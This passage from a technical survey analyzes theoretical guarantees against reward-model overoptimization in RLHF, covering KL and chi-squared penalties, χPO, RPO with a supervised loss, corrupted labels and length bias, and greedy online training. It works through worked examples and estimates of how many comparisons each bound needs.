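where r₁ is a single reward model. If a reward model has an average error of 0.04, of which 0.01 is shared, ten models reduce it to 0.013 and no number reduces it below 0.01. Reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same language model, so they are likely to share errors. Averaging should therefore help more against strange texts that fool only one model than against a common preference for long answers.

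The theorem has the same very large constant as the bound above. With R = 1, λ = 0.1, s = 0.5 and independent errors of typical size 0.1, the bound falls below 1 only with about 6 × 10^16 reward models. Experiments have found that practical ensembles help, but this paper does not test that.

Missing comparisons can also cause large errors. If labellers never compare step-by-step answers with short direct ones, the data do not determine the difference in score between the two groups. Raising every step-by-step answer's score by M then leaves the training loss unchanged but multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(M/λ). The error comes from the missing comparisons, not from the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the frequency of a preference shows the size of the difference in score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead blame the formula, saying it captures only which response is better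 and not by how much.

### Where a KL penalty fails and a chi-squared penalty works

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ask whether overoptimization on a fixed dataset is unavoidable or results from using the data badly. They give an example in which the KL penalty is at fault. A prompt has an ordinary answer with probability 50% and true reward 0.5. It also has two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each, one with true reward 1 and the other with 0. All other answers have true reward 0. The developers know all of this except which rare answer has reward 1.

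With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The fitted reward model may then confuse the two. No method can reliably find the good rare answer from these data, but a careful method should still do about as well as the ordinary answer. The table shows the optimal policy for the mistaken reward model under a KL penalty and under the sum of a chi-squared and a KL penalty, both with weight β.

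| β | KL: share of bad rare answer | KL: mean true reward | Both: share of bad rare answer | Both: mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 | 24.8% | 0.38 |

Under the KL penalty, the bad answer becomes more likely than the ordinary one once β falls below 1/(2·log n), which is 0.072 here. The KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. The chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit falls from 485 million to 21.

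A well-chosen KL penalty still gets 0.47 in this example. Huang and colleagues rule out every β by adding a second prompt whose answers differ only slightly in quality. A β large enough for the first prompt is too large for the second. They prove that, with probability at least 6%, the regret is at least log 2/(16·log n) for every β, while the chi-squared method's regret is of order 1/√n. The difference is large only for very large n, since the lower bound is only 0.006 at n = 1,000.

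Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward, χPO uses β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)). The KL term remains because a pure chi-squared penalty sets some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can't be recovered from those. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the regret against any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C is at most of order

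V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The theorem has four main premises.

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with true rewards between 0 and R, and the compared responses come from the reference policy.
- Realizability: the network can represent the policy that would be optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty.
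- Bounded log-ratios, in a modified form: the rewards implied by any policy in the class differ by at most V between two responses to the same prompt.
- Single-policy coverage: C is finite and not too large for the comparison policy.

The last premise is the main advance, because guarantees for ordinary DPO require the data to cover every policy that training might produce. However, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough when people's choices do not follow any score, for example when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

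The analysis also covers a version with a separate reward model, which is closer to standard RLHF. The policy maximizes the reward model's score minus a slightly smoothed chi-squared penalty. The bound no longer depends on V, but the reward model's class must contain the true reward. The bound also has two further terms, one for the limited number of prompts used in training and one for imperfect optimization. Developers can make the first term small because prompts without labels are easy to collect.

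In a summarization experiment, χPO was much less sensitive to its settings than DPO was. The table shows how often a judge preferred each method's summaries.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting, the two methods' results differ by less than the margin of error. χPO also applies a stronger total penalty at the same β, so some of its stability may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its type.

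### A supervised loss as a form of pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a similar guarantee by being pessimistic about the reward model. Their policy maximizes its value under the least favourable reward model that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. Formally, they solve

max over π, min over r, of { loss(r) + η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref)) },

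where loss(r) is the usual comparison loss, η is the weight of the pessimism, and E_base is the average over a baseline policy such as the distribution of winning responses. A response that the data say little about can receive a low score without raising the loss, so the policy gains nothing by favouring it.

Solving this directly for a language model is impractical, but the problem becomes simple if the maximum and minimum can be swapped. For a fixed r, the best policy is the usual KL-regularized one, and its value is λ·log Z − E_base[r]. Substituting r = λ·log(π/π_ref) + λ·log Z turns this into −λ·E_base[log(π/π_ref)]. The π_ref term is constant, which leaves −ηλ·E_base[log π], the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. The same substitution turns the comparison loss into the DPO loss, so the practical algorithm, RPO, is DPO plus a supervised loss.

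The paper illustrates the effect of the extra loss with three responses, a, b and c, where the only data point is that a beat b. DPO reduces b's probability to zero but does not determine how to divide the rest between a and c, so it may give half to the worthless response c. Adding the supervised loss on the winner moves all the probability to a.

With n comparisons, the regret of the original max-min method is at most of order

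[(1 + e^R)²·(C_D² + 1)·√(log(𝒩/δ)) + KL(π‖π_ref)]/√n,

where π is the comparison policy and 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate every reward model in the class. The coefficient C_D compares the reward models' errors under π with their errors on the dataset. The premises are again bounded rewards, realizability (the class contains the true reward) and coverage of the comparison policy alone.

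The practical version needs one more premise to justify the swap. The simplest sufficient condition is that the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two reward models in the class is also in it. Liu and colleagues give linear and Lipschitz continuous reward classes as examples. The size of the Lipschitz constant does not matter for this step, because averaging two functions with constant L gives another with constant at most L. The class of all functions between 0 and R is also convex, so the assumption does not require similar texts to have similar scores.

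Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex class, and the guarantee can fail without convexity. In Huang and colleagues' example with the second prompt, the reward class contains only two functions. If the data include neither rare answer, both functions have the same DPO loss and the same supervised loss, so DPO with a supervised loss may pick the wrong one. Its regret then has the same lower bound of order 1/log n, whatever the weight of the supervised loss.

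### How many comparisons the bounds require

If one takes the constants literally, both guarantees require an impractical amount of data for large models. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(112 billion) policies, so log |Π| is about 8 × 10^10. With R = 1, V = 2 and C = 1, the χPO bound falls below 1 only after about 17 trillion comparisons, even without its unspecified constant. Counting parameters probably exaggerates the difficulty, since large networks usually generalize better than such counts suggest, but no one has proved that far fewer comparisons are enough for language models.

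The factor e^(2R) is a separate problem. When two responses differ greatly in quality, people almost always choose the same one, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. If true rewards span 10 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, e^(2R) is 485 million, and the required number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor.

### Corrupted labels and long answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, extend the pessimistic method to two other problems. They model a corrupted label by adding an unknown number ξᵢ to the score difference in comparison i, and they subtract ω from the reward for every token of length. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the regret is at most

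(G² + 1)·(3 + e^R)·√((Σ|ξᵢ| + 5·log(𝒩/δ))/n),

where G is a coverage coefficient similar to C_D. The theorem assumes realizability, bounded rewards, coverage and a convex reward class, as before.

With corrupted labels, the bound keeps its usual rate only if Σ|ξᵢ| grows no faster than log n, which is 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. That allows about a dozen corrupted labels with |ξᵢ| = 1. If 1% of labels are corrupted to this degree, the bound stays at or above 1.14 for R = 1 and G = 1, however much data there is.

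The theorem also doesn't show that modelling the noise helps. The algorithm estimates each ξᵢ and penalizes the estimates with weight κ. By the paper's formula, an estimate is nonzero only if the winner's lead in score is less than log(1/κ − 1). The theorem requires κ to be at least σ(R), which makes this threshold −R or lower. Since scores lie between 0 and R, the lead is never below −R, so every estimate is zero. The guarantee therefore covers only settings where the noise model has no effect.

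The regret in the theorem includes the length penalty, so the proof shows that the policy does well on true reward minus ω times length. This supports shorter answers only if the developers chose ω well. If labellers systematically favour long answers, the bias affects most comparisons, and treating it as noise would make Σ|ξᵢ| far too large.

In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method won 7.6% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4. The length penalty alone won 7.3%, plain DPO 6.3% and pessimism alone 5.5%.

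### Bounded regret for greedy training

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies a simple online method, which collects new comparisons as training proceeds. In each round, the current policy generates two or more responses, people choose the best, and the developers refit the reward model and compute the optimal KL-regularized policy for it. The method is greedy because it does nothing special to explore. Earlier work showed that its total regret over T rounds, with the KL penalty included in the objective, grows no faster than log T. Kang proves that the total stays below a fixed limit, however long training continues. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the regret shrinks as fast as e^(−cn) for some constant c.

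The improvement comes partly from a different definition of regret. Kang measures regret only for the response that the reward model ranks highest, so the policy can keep writing poor responses without increasing it.

Besides realizability and a compact reward class, the theorem assumes a margin. For every reward function in the class, the best response to a prompt must score at least some Δ > 0 higher than every other response. Once the fitted reward function is close enough to the true one, both give the same response the highest reward, so the regret is zero from then on. Without the margin, the fitted function could keep giving the highest reward to slightly worse responses.

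Kang defends the margin as a difference that users would notice. But in text, the best answer has many variants that are just as good, and the margin would require that even adding a comma lower the true reward by at least Δ. This is close to the opposite of a smoothness assumption. If the reward function has a Lipschitz constant below Δ in edit distance, a single edit to the best response changes its reward by less than Δ, which violates the margin. The theorem might still apply if one treated equally good answers as a single response, but there would then need to be a clear gap between the best group and the rest.

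The constants also depend on coverage. Suppose two reward functions in the class have different best responses but differ only on responses with total probability q under the reference policy. A dataset of n pairs contains none of these responses with probability (1 − q)^(2n), in which case no method can tell the functions apart. So c can't be much larger than 2q. For q = 10^(−12), the exponential decrease becomes noticeable only after hundreds of billions of comparisons.

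### Fresh labels during training

New labels on the trained policy's responses help most with those the reward model overrates, because training makes the policy produce them more often. In the example with two rare answers, suppose the reward model has swapped their rewards and β is 0.05. The KL-regularized policy then gives the bad answer 96% of the time. If each new comparison pairs a response from this policy with one from the reference policy, nearly half of the comparisons are between the bad answer and the ordinary one. The reward model predicts that the bad answer will win 62% of these, but it wins only 38%. About 25 such comparisons give odds of roughly 20 to 1 against the mistaken reward model, so about 50 new labels should be enough. In the original dataset, only one comparison in 500 includes either rare answer.

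Good responses that the reward model underrates are harder to find, because the policy rarely produces them. In Kang's method, if scores lie between −R and R, the policy can reduce a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(2R/λ). For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the current policy could produce such a response about 485 million times less often than the reference policy, so greedy collection can make coverage of these responses worse.

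Chen and colleagues address this in their online algorithm by reversing the sign of the pessimistic term. The policy then favours responses that might be good according to some reward model that fits the data. Their guarantee no longer requires the initial data to cover the comparison policy, and it does not require a convex reward class. It depends instead on a coverability coefficient G_on, which is finite if some single policy, which nobody has to know, gives reasonable probability to everything that any policy in the class might write. After T rounds, the regret is at most

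37·(3 + e^R)·log T·√(G_on·(log(4T𝒩/δ) + Σ|ξᵢ|)/T).

This relaxes the requirement, because the covering policy need not be the reference policy, but G_on can still be very large. If the class contains a million policies, no two of which ever write the same response, G_on is at least a million. Even with G_on = 1, R = 1, no corrupted labels and only one candidate reward function, the bound stays above 1 until about 400 million rounds.

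Huang and colleagues likewise note that fully online methods can do without coverage conditions but need active exploration, and that collecting labels during training is often too costly or impractical. The number of labels needed depends on how many separate mistakes the reward model makes, and every correction assumes that people judge the unfamiliar text correctly.
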